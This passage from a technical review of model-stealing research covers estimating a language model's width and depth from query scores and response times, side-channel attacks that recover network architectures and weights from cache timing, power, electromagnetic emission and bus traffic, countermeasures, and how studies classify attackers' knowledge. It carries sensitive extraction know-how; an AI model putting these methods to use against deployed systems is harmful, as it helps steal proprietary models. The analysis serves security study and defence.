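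To find the width, the attacker still needs scores for the same tokens under many prompts, but now has to wait for those tokens to appear by chance. Ellis and colleagues send mixtures of emoji, Braille and other scripts, which spread the model's probability over many possible next tokens, and repeat each prompt up to a million times. They keep a set of prompts and tokens for which they have each token's score under each prompt. As in the earlier attack, they estimate the number of independent directions in which the scores vary.

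For the depth, they send long prompts and ask for very short answers. The response time $T$ is then roughly

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the prompt and $d$ the width. They estimate $\beta$ and $\alpha$ by timing open models whose depth they know, then solve for the target's $L$. A formula for a typical architecture turns the width and depth into a parameter count. Because the timing fixes the product of width and depth, a width that is 20% too low makes the depth 25% too high. The parameter count, which grows roughly with $L d^2$, then comes out 20% too low.

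On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. Given the right width, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. That is usually accurate enough to tell a 10-billion-parameter model from a 100-billion-parameter one, but not from a 15-billion-parameter one.

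Estimates for secret commercial models could be worse. Ellis and colleagues looked up some of each model's internal proportions for the parameter formula where they could, which an attacker couldn't do for a secret architecture. They also say they didn't test varied serving environments. Even their largest budget didn't produce enough data to find Llama-3.1-8B's width of 4,096, and wider models would need more.

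The attack also typically takes about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. This is 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier attack needs for a similar estimate of width. Timing uses only 10 million of the 400 billion tokens, so at the same price per token, an attacker who already knew the width could estimate the depth for about $10.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from text alone, by asking it 1,400 questions about obscure facts. A model can't work out the exact year a little-known organisation was founded, so to answer correctly it must have stored the year in its parameters. Storing the year takes about nine bits, even if the model can narrow it down to the last five centuries. The method compares the model's score with those of open models of known size. The estimate would presumably be too high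 for a model that was trained on unusually many such facts or could look up the answers.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) reports that a simple classifier, given a model's answers to follow-up questions, could often distinguish models of different sizes almost perfectly, even within one family. Customers could use this to detect whether a provider had switched to a smaller, cheaper model without telling them. Like the meta-model for digit classifiers, this classifier learns from examples of the models it has to recognise, so customers would need answers from both the promised model and its likely replacements.

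## Side-channel attacks on the machine that runs the model

Ellis and colleagues estimated a language model's depth partly from the time it took to answer. Response time is a simple example of a side channel, a physical or software trace of a computation. An attacker who can get closer to the machine can also observe its memory access, power use and electromagnetic emissions. Some side-channel attacks don't need the model's answers.

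### Why a running network leaves traces

A processor works through a network layer by layer, and different types of layer need different amounts and kinds of work. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, argue that these differences produce distinct physical patterns on any hardware. They recorded the magnetic signal of a graphics processor (GPU) and used it to identify a network's steps and reconstruct the order of its layers.

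The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes typical patterns in power and electromagnetic traces. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, produce repeating peaks. ReLU units produce sharp spikes, and the softmax function produces a smooth curve. The time each step takes helps the attacker estimate the size of the filters or the number of units. Layers are harder to count on chips that do many calculations in parallel.

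A chip uses power when its bits switch between 0 and 1, so its power use depends slightly on the values it is processing. An attacker who measures power use can therefore look for the model's weights, not just its architecture.

### Access, channel and goal

In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues classify side-channel attacks by the attacker's access, the channel and the goal. An attacker with software access can run a program on the same machine as the model, while one with hardware access can observe the device itself.

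| Access | Channel | What the attacker observes | What the attacks seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Timing | How long the model takes to run | Architecture |
| Software | Cache | Which parts of a shared memory the model has used | Architecture |
| Hardware | Memory | The pattern of reads and writes | Architecture and parameters |
| Hardware | PCIe bus | Traffic between the main processor and the GPU | Architecture and parameters |
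| Hardware | Electromagnetic | Emission from the chip | Architecture and parameters |
| Hardware | Power | The chip's power use | Architecture and parameters |

Access and channel are less closely linked than the table makes them look. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, another survey, treats them as independent, since a program that shares a chip with the model can observe timing through the cache. The 2023 survey describes a power attack by Dubey and colleagues under hardware access, even though the attack targets a network on a remote chip that several customers share. Ellis and colleagues measured response times without either kind of access.

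### Architecture from the cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that several programs may share. An attacker can time their own reads to tell whether the model has recently used a particular part of the cache. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) uses this timing to track a network's matrix multiplications, which make up most of its computation.

The architecture determines how many matrix multiplications the model performs and how large the matrices are. For example, a fully connected layer with 2,048 inputs and 128 units multiplies its inputs by a matrix of 2,048 by 128 weights. An attacker who learns the sizes of the matrices learns the sizes of the layers. The weights stay hidden because the program normally reads the same memory locations whatever the weights' values. For VGG, a well-known family of image classifiers, the attack reduced more than $10^{35}$ possible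 architectures to 16.

Oliynyk and colleagues rate narrowing $10^{35}$ possibilities to 16 as a partial success, but they rate an attack by Hong and colleagues, which identified two architectures from a list of 13 candidates, as a full success. Picking one of 13 equally likely candidates takes less than 4 bits of information, whereas the narrowing takes about 112. The ratings therefore reflect whether an attack ended with a single answer, not how much the attacker learned. Choosing from a short list may still be enough in practice, because networks on small devices may use popular existing architectures, as *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) points out.

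### Weights from electromagnetic emission

Batina and colleagues (2019) were among the first to adapt a method for recovering the secret keys of ciphers to neural networks. It relies on the way a chip calculates a unit's weighted total, adding one product at a time:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_i$ its weight and $z_i$ the running total so far. Researchers usually assume that the signal rises either with the number of 1s in the binary form of the running total (its Hamming weight) or with the number of bits that change from one total to the next (the Hamming distance). An attacker who knows the inputs can try many values for the first weight, predict the signal for each and keep the value whose predictions correlate best with the recorded traces. The attacker then does the same for the second weight and so on through the network.

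Suppose the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. A first weight of 3 gives products of 3, 9, 15 and 21, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15, 25 and 35, which contain 2, 4, 3 and 3 ones. If the signal is strongest for the third input, 3 fits better than 5. But the attacker can't tell a weight of 2 from a weight of 4. Both give products with 1, 2, 2 and 3 ones, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits.

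Batina and colleagues extracted the number of layers in a neural network, the number of units in each layer, the activation functions (such as ReLU) and the weights. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues rate the architecture as fully recovered and the weights as partly recovered. In *SoK*, a 2024 systematic review of physical side-channel attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues list the attack as recovering 7 bits of each 32-bit weight. Joud and colleagues later identified problems with ReLU units, biases and the spread of errors from one weight to the next.

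### Weights from the PCIe bus

When a GPU runs a model, it receives the architecture and weights from the rest of the computer, usually over a connection called the PCIe bus. Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker who observes this traffic, if it is unencrypted, can reconstruct the model with identical architecture, hyper-parameters and parameters. Their attack, Hermes, therefore doesn't need to infer weights from faint signals. They tested it on networks that included the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

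Only three of the 12 parameter-theft entries in the 2023 survey's table of side-channel attacks are marked as fully successful. One is Hermes. Another, by Jap and colleagues, recovers decision trees instead of neural networks. In the third, Breier and colleagues deliberately cause errors in the chip to reveal the few layers that an owner has retrained in an otherwise known network. Horváth and colleagues would not count this third attack as a side-channel attack, because they limit the term to passive observation. None of the three shows that an attacker can recover all the weights of a neural network just by observing power use or emissions.

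### How far weight recovery goes

The most thorough test of that question is *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, by Qaiss, Horváth and colleagues. They simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and records the Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step without noise. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher. Even with 150,000 traces, Qaiss and colleagues couldn't recover every weight of a small image classifier with eight layers.

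One reason is rounding. The networks used 16-bit arithmetic, in which the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so adding 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8. Slightly different weights can therefore produce the same total. Another reason is that a network gradually discards information as it classifies an image, so the values in its deeper layers vary less from one image to the next and give the attacker less to compare.

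An attacker who only wants a useful copy has a much easier task. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copy of the small classifier was about as accurate as the target, at roughly 84%. VGG-11, which has 11 layers, needed 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the paper's count, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation cost over $5,000.

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are a small sample, but VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights (about 9.7 and 11 million), so size probably doesn't explain the difference. The number of traces also grew quickly within VGG-11, from 500 for approximate recovery of the second layer to 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 for the next three.

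Even a small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed to attack the eight-layer network by a factor of about 100. To estimate realistic noise, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulation until it matched the results of BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack on GPUs in small devices. As in BarraCUDA, the simulation used random weights and inputs and supplied the correct earlier weights at each step. Under these favourable conditions, the simulated attack used 12.24 million traces to recover 85.76% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76.39% of the second layer's. With a trained network, realistic images and no correct weights supplied, it recovered 33.9% and 1.74% from the same number of traces.

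These figures come from simulated traces with an estimated noise level. The simulation leaves out many practical difficulties, such as aligning the recordings, so real attacks would probably do worse.

Researchers disagree more about how errors spread. Horváth and colleagues concluded from simulations in 2024 that errors passing from layer to layer make the existing methods inefficient. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind that review, found that small errors often disappear. When they changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding made the running totals match again within a few steps more than 80% of the time. Larger errors can still do serious damage. In some of their copies, the weights leading to one class in the last layer had the wrong sign, so the copy consistently misclassified that class. An attacker could detect and correct this with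 a few labelled images.

### What the attacker needs to know

Side-channel attacks fit poorly into schemes that sort attackers by what they know about the target's data, outputs and architecture. An attacker who records bus traffic may know none of these and send no queries, but still needs access to the machine, which most customers of a cloud service don't have. Access is easier in edge computing, where models run on devices in users' hands. Zhao and colleagues list edge computing among the settings vulnerable to electromagnetic and cache-timing attacks.

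Horváth and colleagues separate the attacker's general capabilities from the knowledge needed for each goal. They assume that the attacker is physically near a device without countermeasures, can record its power use and emissions, and has an identical device to practise on. Of the 12 attacks in their table that seek only the architecture, five require no further knowledge and seven require the model's inputs. All 11 attacks that recover weights require the inputs as well as the architecture, which the attacker must either know or extract first.

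Knowing the inputs is different from making queries, because the attacker doesn't need the model's answers. Qaiss and colleagues recovered deep layers much more reliably with realistic images than with random ones. For weight recovery, an attacker with problem-domain data thus has an advantage over one with random noise, as in most attacks that train a substitute model. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues give side-channel attacks as examples of attacks that may need no data at all, which is true of some attacks on the architecture.

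Hybrid attacks are even harder to place:

- Yu and colleagues read a network's architecture from electromagnetic traces, then trained a substitute model using adversarial examples as queries.
- Duddu and colleagues used timing to find a network's depth, then searched for an architecture whose predictions matched the target's. This attack also requires original training data.
- Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used electromagnetic traces to find out which ReLU units were on. An attacker who sees only labels can't observe this directly, and it helps them calculate the weights.

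Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers whose weights they had recovered before recovery started to fail, and trained the remaining layers on labelled images. An attacker can tell roughly where recovery starts to fail, because the best candidate for each weight no longer stands out from the rest. Recovering more layers reduced the number of images needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy, and made adversarial examples transfer better to the target. The labels came from a public dataset, so the attacker would not need to query the target for them.

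Side-channel information may help an attacker with one goal but not another. When Li and Merkel added power measurements to the training of a substitute model, its weights became more similar to the target's, but transferability did not improve. A classification of hybrid attacks would need to record access to the device alongside knowledge of the data, outputs and architecture, because none of these can replace the others.

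### How good is the evidence?

In 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues judged that evaluations of side-channel attacks relied mostly on anecdotal evidence and qualitative claims. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues left these attacks out of their comparison of behaviour-stealing attacks because side-channel attacks seek exact properties instead of similar behaviour, and because the attacker's capabilities aren't easily comparable with those of someone who sends queries.

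The exclusion makes sense for attacks that only recover an architecture or weights. There is no obvious way to compare a thousand queries with a thousand power traces, especially when the attacker must also get hold of the device to collect the traces. The exclusion is less convincing for hybrid attacks that end with a substitute model, because researchers can measure that model's accuracy and fidelity in the usual way and could report the side channel as an additional capability.

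The review by Horváth and colleagues supports the 2023 conclusion about the evidence. Of the 11 attacks on weights in their table, eight ran on FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), two on ordinary processors and one on a GPU. Each platform leaks information differently, so success on one is weak evidence that an attack would work on another. Many of the targets were simple fully connected networks, or binary networks in which each weight is a single bit.

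More recent work reports better numbers but not yet a complete attack. Qaiss and colleagues know of no earlier attack that recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a small device. They say that Kraken, a 2026 electromagnetic attack on GPUs, assumes the attacker already knows the preceding weights. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) studied real devices in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, but the leaked secret was what users did with the devices, not the model's weights.

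Recovering all the weights of a commercial language model from power use looks unlikely with current methods. Qaiss and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has 96 layers and Google's PaLM has 118, far more than the 21 in the network they failed to copy. Smaller leaks, such as the response times that Ellis and colleagues used to estimate depth, are more plausible.

### Countermeasures

Oliynyk and colleagues found few defences designed specifically against side-channel attacks on models. They report that owners mainly rely on ordinary security measures, such as strict access control, dedicated machines and isolation between programs. The researchers expect these measures to have limited reach and call for protection built into the models.

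Isolation works well against cache attacks, which require the attacker to share hardware with the model. It does little to protect a model inside a camera or a drone, because the attacker may own the device. Encryption also protects only part of the process. Encrypting bus traffic could stop Hermes, but the chip has to decrypt the weights before using them, which allowed Yoshida and colleagues to recover encrypted parameters from electromagnetic emissions. Hua and colleagues showed that even when an accelerator's memory is protected, the pattern of reads and writes can reveal a network's architecture and some information about its parameters.

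Hardware researchers already have several more specific countermeasures, most of them developed for ciphers. Horváth and colleagues describe four:

- Constant-time programs take equally long whatever the secret values are.
- Special circuits, such as dual-rail logic, reduce the dependence of power use on the data.
- Masking combines each secret value with random numbers.
- Shielding blocks electromagnetic emission.

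To mask the number 13, for instance, a chip could draw a random number $r$ and process $13 + r$ and $r$ separately. Each part looks random on its own, and the chip can subtract one result from the other at the end. This works well for the multiplications and additions in a network, although the chip has to do them at least twice. ReLU is harder to mask because whether its output is zero depends on both parts together.

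Some researchers had adapted these methods to neural networks before the 2023 survey. Maji and colleagues, who had used timing and power measurements to recover networks from small processors, proposed a constant-time version of ReLU and a special number format to remove the timing leak. In 2020, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu presented *MaskedNet*, which they called the first neural-network hardware designed to resist power analysis. The gap that Oliynyk and colleagues identified is therefore partly a gap between research communities, since some defences had appeared in work on hardware security.

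Less is known about how well these methods protect large networks, since the general threat model of Horváth and colleagues assumes a device without countermeasures. A partial defence could still make weight recovery impractical, because in the simulations a little noise greatly increased the number of traces needed. Hiding the architecture would be harder, because an attacker can sometimes read a network's layers from a single trace.

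## The attacker's knowledge of data, outputs and architecture

An attacker who can only send queries has to decide which images to send, how to use the answers and what kind of network to train. In August 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows when making these choices. Their scheme has four kinds of data, three kinds of output and two cases for the architecture, giving 24 combinations.

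Suppose a company has trained a bird classifier on its own photo collection. An attacker with original data has photographs from that collection or from the same distribution. Problem-domain data are bird photographs from another source, and non-problem-domain data are photographs of other things, such as furniture or cars. A data-free attacker trains the substitute model without real images, usually on the output of an image generator. The classifier may return labels, confidence scores, or explanations and gradients. The substitute may have the same architecture as the classifier or a different one.

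### What each kind of data is worth

The best evidence comes from Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, a controlled study published in March, five months before the 24-case scheme. Its three target models all classify CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks:

- SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters, is 91.76% accurate.
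- A ResNet-34 with about 21 million parameters, trained from scratch, is 93.61% accurate.
- Another ResNet-34, which started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, is 97.14% accurate.

All three targets return only labels. The researchers tried 180 attacks against each target, combining three substitute architectures, three datasets, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The original data were CIFAR-10 images. The problem-domain data came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, and the artificial images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The study did not include unrelated photographs.

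This table gives the fidelity of a ResNet-18 substitute to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, when the attacker picks images at random:

| Attacker's data | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 82.50% | 88.54% | 91.01% | 92.40% | 93.40% |
| Problem-domain (CINIC-10) | 71.49% | 82.24% | 84.69% | 87.52% | 89.64% |
| Artificial | 66.32% | 69.52% | 73.40% | 76.19% | 77.28% |

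A thousand original images were worth about as much as 5,000 problem-domain images, and more than 45,000 artificial ones. With more queries, the attacker with problem-domain data nearly caught up, and the gap in fidelity shrank from 11 points to less than 4. The attacker with artificial images stayed at least 16 points behind at every budget. (CINIC-10's creators built it by adding shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10 itself, so unless the attacker's sample left out the CIFAR-10 images, these results flatter problem-domain data somewhat.)

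Choosing images by active learning helped in some cases. In this method, the attacker looks for images near the current substitute's class boundaries and sends the target a varied selection of them. With 10,000 artificial images, this raised the ResNet-18 substitute's fidelity by 3 to 5 points, depending on the target. With 1,000, it made little difference to fidelity and sometimes lowered it, probably because a substitute trained on so few images is a poor guide to which ones would improve it.

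The attacker's data also affect how well the attacker can judge the attack's success. An attacker without original data has to test the substitute on images like those used to train it. In the 45,000-query attacks in the table, the attacker with CINIC-10 images would have measured a fidelity of 77.88%, compared with 89.64% on CIFAR-10's test images. The attacker with artificial images would have measured 92.94%, although fidelity on CIFAR-10's test images was only 77.28%.

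Oliynyk and colleagues infer that CINIC-10 is harder to classify than CIFAR-10, that the artificial images are easier, and that attackers do better with harder data. The last inference is weaker because it rests on one harder and one easier dataset. The harder one also consists of real photographs, which might explain the attackers' better results equally well.

### Original data that the target has never seen

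Under the August scheme, data that researchers hold out for the attacker counts as original data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, for example, uses 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing.

In the March study, the attacker's original images come from the 50,000 used to train the target. A trained network usually classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so the attacker receives something close to the true labels and sees few of the target's mistakes. This should help an attacker seeking accuracy more than one seeking fidelity.

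The results are consistent with this explanation. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18 substitute was 95.29% accurate, better than the target's 93.61%, but its fidelity was only 93.40%. With CINIC-10 images, most of which the target had not seen, accuracy and fidelity were almost equal, at 89.43% and 89.64%. The term "original data" therefore covers two kinds of attacker, and which of them does better could depend on the success measure.

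This may also affect one of the study's main conclusions, that the target's accuracy limits the substitute's fidelity. When target and substitute had the same architecture and the attacker sent 45,000 original images, fidelity came close to the target's accuracy in all three cases but never exceeded it. The substitute for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its wrong ones. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that more accurate targets are easier to copy.

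That limit seems to hold as a tendency, but it isn't strict. In the same study, a ResNet-34 substitute matched SimpleNet's predictions on 91.95% of test images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. Its comparison with earlier work includes an attack by Pape and colleagues with 94.09% fidelity to a target that was 93.70% accurate. An attacker who sent images that weren't in the target's training data would observe more of the target's mistakes, and might copy more of them.

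### Knockoff Nets and unrelated photographs

Orekondy and colleagues designed Knockoff Nets for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's training data or internals, or even what its classes mean. The attacker might learn that a picture belongs to class 17 without knowing that class 17 is a species of wren. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, pointed out that this attacker still has pre-trained image classifiers to build on, as many real photographs as they like, and a full set of confidence scores for each photograph.

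Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on three of the original tasks and two new ones, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of its 1,000 classes. The last two columns give the substitute's accuracy as a share of the target's.

| What the target classifies | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Share recovered | Share in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
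| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% | 96% |
| Bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 91% | 89% |
| Diabetic eye disease | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% | 82% |
| Traffic signs | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% | – |

The attack therefore worked for a second team, though less well on eye disease.

The first row is hard to categorise by data because the "unrelated" photographs show many of the objects that the target recognises. The August scheme requires only that most of the images be unrelated, which is easy to satisfy. Caltech has 256 classes, so an overlap of 42% means about 108 shared classes. If each matches one ImageNet class, only about 11% of the attacker's photographs are related to the task, yet they cover 42% of the target's classes. It would be more informative to measure the share of the target's classes that the attacker's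 images cover.

Even that measure depends on how someone compares the classes. Atli and colleagues count no overlap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but later note that ImageNet contains the same families of classes. For instance, CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, while ImageNet has one for each of many breeds. An attacker with ImageNet therefore has thousands of pictures of dogs, even though the class names don't match.

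The category also includes much worse data than ImageNet. When Atli and colleagues attacked the other four targets with photographs of retinas, the substitutes' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%. Retina and ImageNet photographs are both non-problem-domain data for a traffic-sign classifier, but an attacker who sends only retina photographs sees a very narrow range of the target's behaviour.

A large and varied collection can still cover some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 target assigned relatively few of the ImageNet photographs to "horse" or "deer", so the substitute had few examples of either. The substitute's accuracy was 79% on horses and 92% on trucks, while the target's was 96% on both.

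Atli and colleagues argue that some assumptions in Knockoff Nets were too generous to the attacker, since commercial services often return only the top few scores. They argue that others were not generous enough, since an attacker would probably know what a service is for and could collect suitable images from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. They say that such an attacker would be more effective and harder to detect, but they did not run the attack with related images to measure the gain.

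Comparing the March study with Atli and colleagues' paper gives a rough estimate of how much the attacker's data matters. In both, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34 copied another ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34 that classified CIFAR-10 images and returned only labels. Atli and colleagues' substitute reached 53.6% accuracy with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, while the March study's reached 93.28% with 45,000 CINIC-10 images. The difference isn't entirely due to the data, because later attacks made better use of unrelated photographs, and one reached 83.06% with 30,000 queries.

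Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the earlier Copycat CNN experiments compared unrelated and problem-domain images unevenly. The attacker sent 3.4 million unrelated images and only 269,000 problem-domain ones. Unrelated data seemed better because the substitute trained on it reached 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the one trained on problem-domain images reached 90.0%.

### "Data-free" attacks that depend on real images

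*ES Attack* (2020) strictly defines a data-free attacker as one who has neither the target's training data nor any related data. The random-noise attack by Roberts and colleagues also meets this definition. The artificial-image attack in the March study probably does not, although the researchers call it data-free because they trained the substitute only on generated images.

Stable Diffusion was trained on real photographs, and the attacker has to describe in a prompt what it should generate. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote prompts for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they listed more than 30 kinds of bird, such as cassowaries and nuthatches. Unlike the Knockoff Nets attacker, this attacker has to know the target's classes. The ResNet substitutes also started from weights trained on real photographs from ImageNet.

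Those starting weights probably account for much of the attack's success. With 10,000 artificial images, the ResNet-18 substitute matched the from-scratch ResNet-34's predictions on 73.40% of test images. A SimpleNet substitute, trained from scratch on the same images, reached 43.49%. The two substitutes also differ in architecture, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap.

In August, Oliynyk and colleagues conceded that an attacker who must train a generator on real photographs needs the same data as one who sends the photographs directly to the target model. They kept their broad definition of "data-free" because many attackers who don't collect photographs use a generator that someone else trained on photographs.

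With this definition, the four kinds of data don't form a ranking from strong to weak. The scheme treats data-free attackers as having the weakest knowledge. Yet the Stable Diffusion attack reached 78.55% fidelity with 10,000 queries and active learning, while three earlier attacks that sent 10,000 to 12,000 unrelated photographs and received only labels reached between 64.23% and 75.40%. The attacks had different targets, but the comparison suggests that knowing the class names can help an attacker more than having real but unrelated photographs. The August recommendations ask researchers to report any pre-trained models and any data used to train a generator, and should also ask them to report knowledge of the class names.

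### Labels, scores and explanations

A label from a ten-class classifier contains at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. Confidence scores are ten numbers, nine of them independent because they add up to 1. A gradient contains one number for every input value, which makes 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. For a linear model, a single gradient gives away all the weights:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_x f(x) = w$$

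A deep network's gradient changes from one input to another, so an attacker needs gradients for many inputs. The explanations services offer, such as highlighted regions of an image, are also usually less detailed than a full gradient.

Atli and colleagues measured how much the Knockoff Nets attacker loses by seeing only labels:

| What the target classifies | Number of classes | Substitute's accuracy with scores | With labels only |
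|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. An attacker who spreads 100,000 labels evenly gets only 500 for each of 200 bird species, but 10,000 for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Scores help because each answer gives information about every species. This explanation fits the two largest losses. It doesn't explain why the attacker lost 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 but less than one point on 43 kinds of traffic sign. Atli and colleagues describe the loss on CIFAR-10 as low or zero, which their own figures contradict.

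The substitute for the CIFAR-10 classifier was 88.2% accurate in the earlier experiment and 71.1% in this one, though the attacker received all the scores in both. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The March study's comparison of published attacks uses the score-based result from the earlier experiment and the label-based result from the later one, so scores appear to improve accuracy by 34.6 points over labels, instead of the 17.5 points found within the later experiment.

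Atli and colleagues expected the attack to work less well on commercial services, because Clarifai returned ten labels per image and Google at most 20 out of more than 10,000. That expectation may be too optimistic, since in the ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the top five scores were at least as useful as all 1,000.

It is harder to judge how much explanations help an attacker. In August, Oliynyk and colleagues cited work by Miura and colleagues in which an attacker with explanations did better than one with scores. In the March comparison, a data-free attack on CIFAR-10 that used both explanations and scores reached 92.3% accuracy with 20 million queries. Attacks that used only scores, with the same number of queries and targets of almost the same accuracy, ranged from 88.1% to 94.02%, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as the explanations.

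### Architecture and pre-trained weights

Knowing the target's architecture helped the attacker little in the March study. When the attacker sent 45,000 original images to a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 93.50% fidelity and a ResNet-18 reached 93.40%. With 1,000 images, the ResNet-18 reached 82.50% and the ResNet-34 reached 78.74%, perhaps because a smaller network needs less data. Against a SimpleNet target, the SimpleNet substitute had the lowest fidelity of the three substitutes at every query budget. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to choose an architecture that suits their own data instead of matching the target's.

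The 24-case scheme can misclassify an attacker's knowledge because it records only whether the substitute and target have the same architecture. An attacker who knows that the target is a SimpleNet has good reason to train a ResNet-34, but the scheme would then put them with attackers who don't know the architecture. An attacker who doesn't know it could also match it by luck, since 20 of the 47 papers in the August corpus attack a ResNet-34. A match may be more useful for making adversarial examples, as Juuti and colleagues found that it raised transferability. The March study can't settle this, because the researchers altered the images so slightly that no more than 16% of the adversarial examples transferred.

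Pre-trained weights appear to matter much more. A network trained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise general features such as edges, textures and fur, so an attacker who starts from its weights has less to learn from the target. In August, Oliynyk and colleagues called pre-trained models a part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier work had overlooked. Nobody had used them to classify attacks, but Atli and colleagues had listed them among the assumptions of Knockoff Nets in 2019 and tested their effect.

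In that test, all the substitutes were pre-trained and the queries were ImageNet photographs:

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 substitute | VGG-16 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

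Atli and colleagues list mismatched architectures among the conditions that weaken the attack. But switching the substitute from ResNet-34 to VGG-16 weakened the attack by only about 5 points against the pre-trained targets, and strengthened it slightly against the others. Results differed much more between targets that had been pre-trained and targets that had not. Pre-training is the most likely explanation, but the targets in the two groups also differ in size and accuracy, which could also explain the gap.

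Training a target from scratch did not make it hard to steal when the attacker had images of the kinds of objects it classifies. With 45,000 CINIC-10 images, the pre-trained ResNet-18 substitute in the March study reached 89.64% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 91.76% to the pre-trained one, a difference of only about 2 points. Atli and colleagues' targets may have been harder to copy because a network trained only on traffic signs has no consistent way of classifying a photograph of a piano. A target pre-trained on ImageNet would respond to the piano more predictably, and in ways that a substitute with the same pre-training could easily learn.

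Oliynyk and colleagues also conclude that an attacker benefits from training the substitute in the same way as the target, either from scratch or from pre-trained weights. Their evidence is that a SimpleNet substitute, trained from scratch on 45,000 artificial images, reached 68.34% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch but only 51.01% to the pre-trained one. This shows which target is easier to copy with SimpleNet, but an attacker needs to know which substitute works best against a given target. With the same images, the pre-trained ResNet-18 substitute did better against both targets, at 77.28% and 74.00%, so an attacker who can get pre-trained weights should probably use them however the target was trained.

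The advantage of a pre-trained substitute depends on the query budget. With 1,000 original images, the pre-trained ResNet-18 agreed with the target, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, on 82.50% of test images, while the SimpleNet substitute agreed with it on only 51.01%. With 45,000 images, the gap was 2 percentage points. The study can't show how much of the gap is due to pre-training, because SimpleNet was the only substitute trained from scratch and the researchers didn't test it with pre-trained weights. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that attacks perform much worse without pre-trained weights, but their pre-training data overlapped with the target's training data.

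The August scheme leaves out pre-training because too few papers report it. Adding whether the substitute was pre-trained would double the number of cases to 48, and adding the same for the target would bring it to 96. Most of those cases would be empty, but the added detail would show that some comparisons classed as fair under the current scheme are not. For example, two attackers who both send unrelated photographs, see only labels and use a different architecture from the target's currently count as equals, even if only one of them starts from ImageNet weights.

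### Which cases researchers have studied

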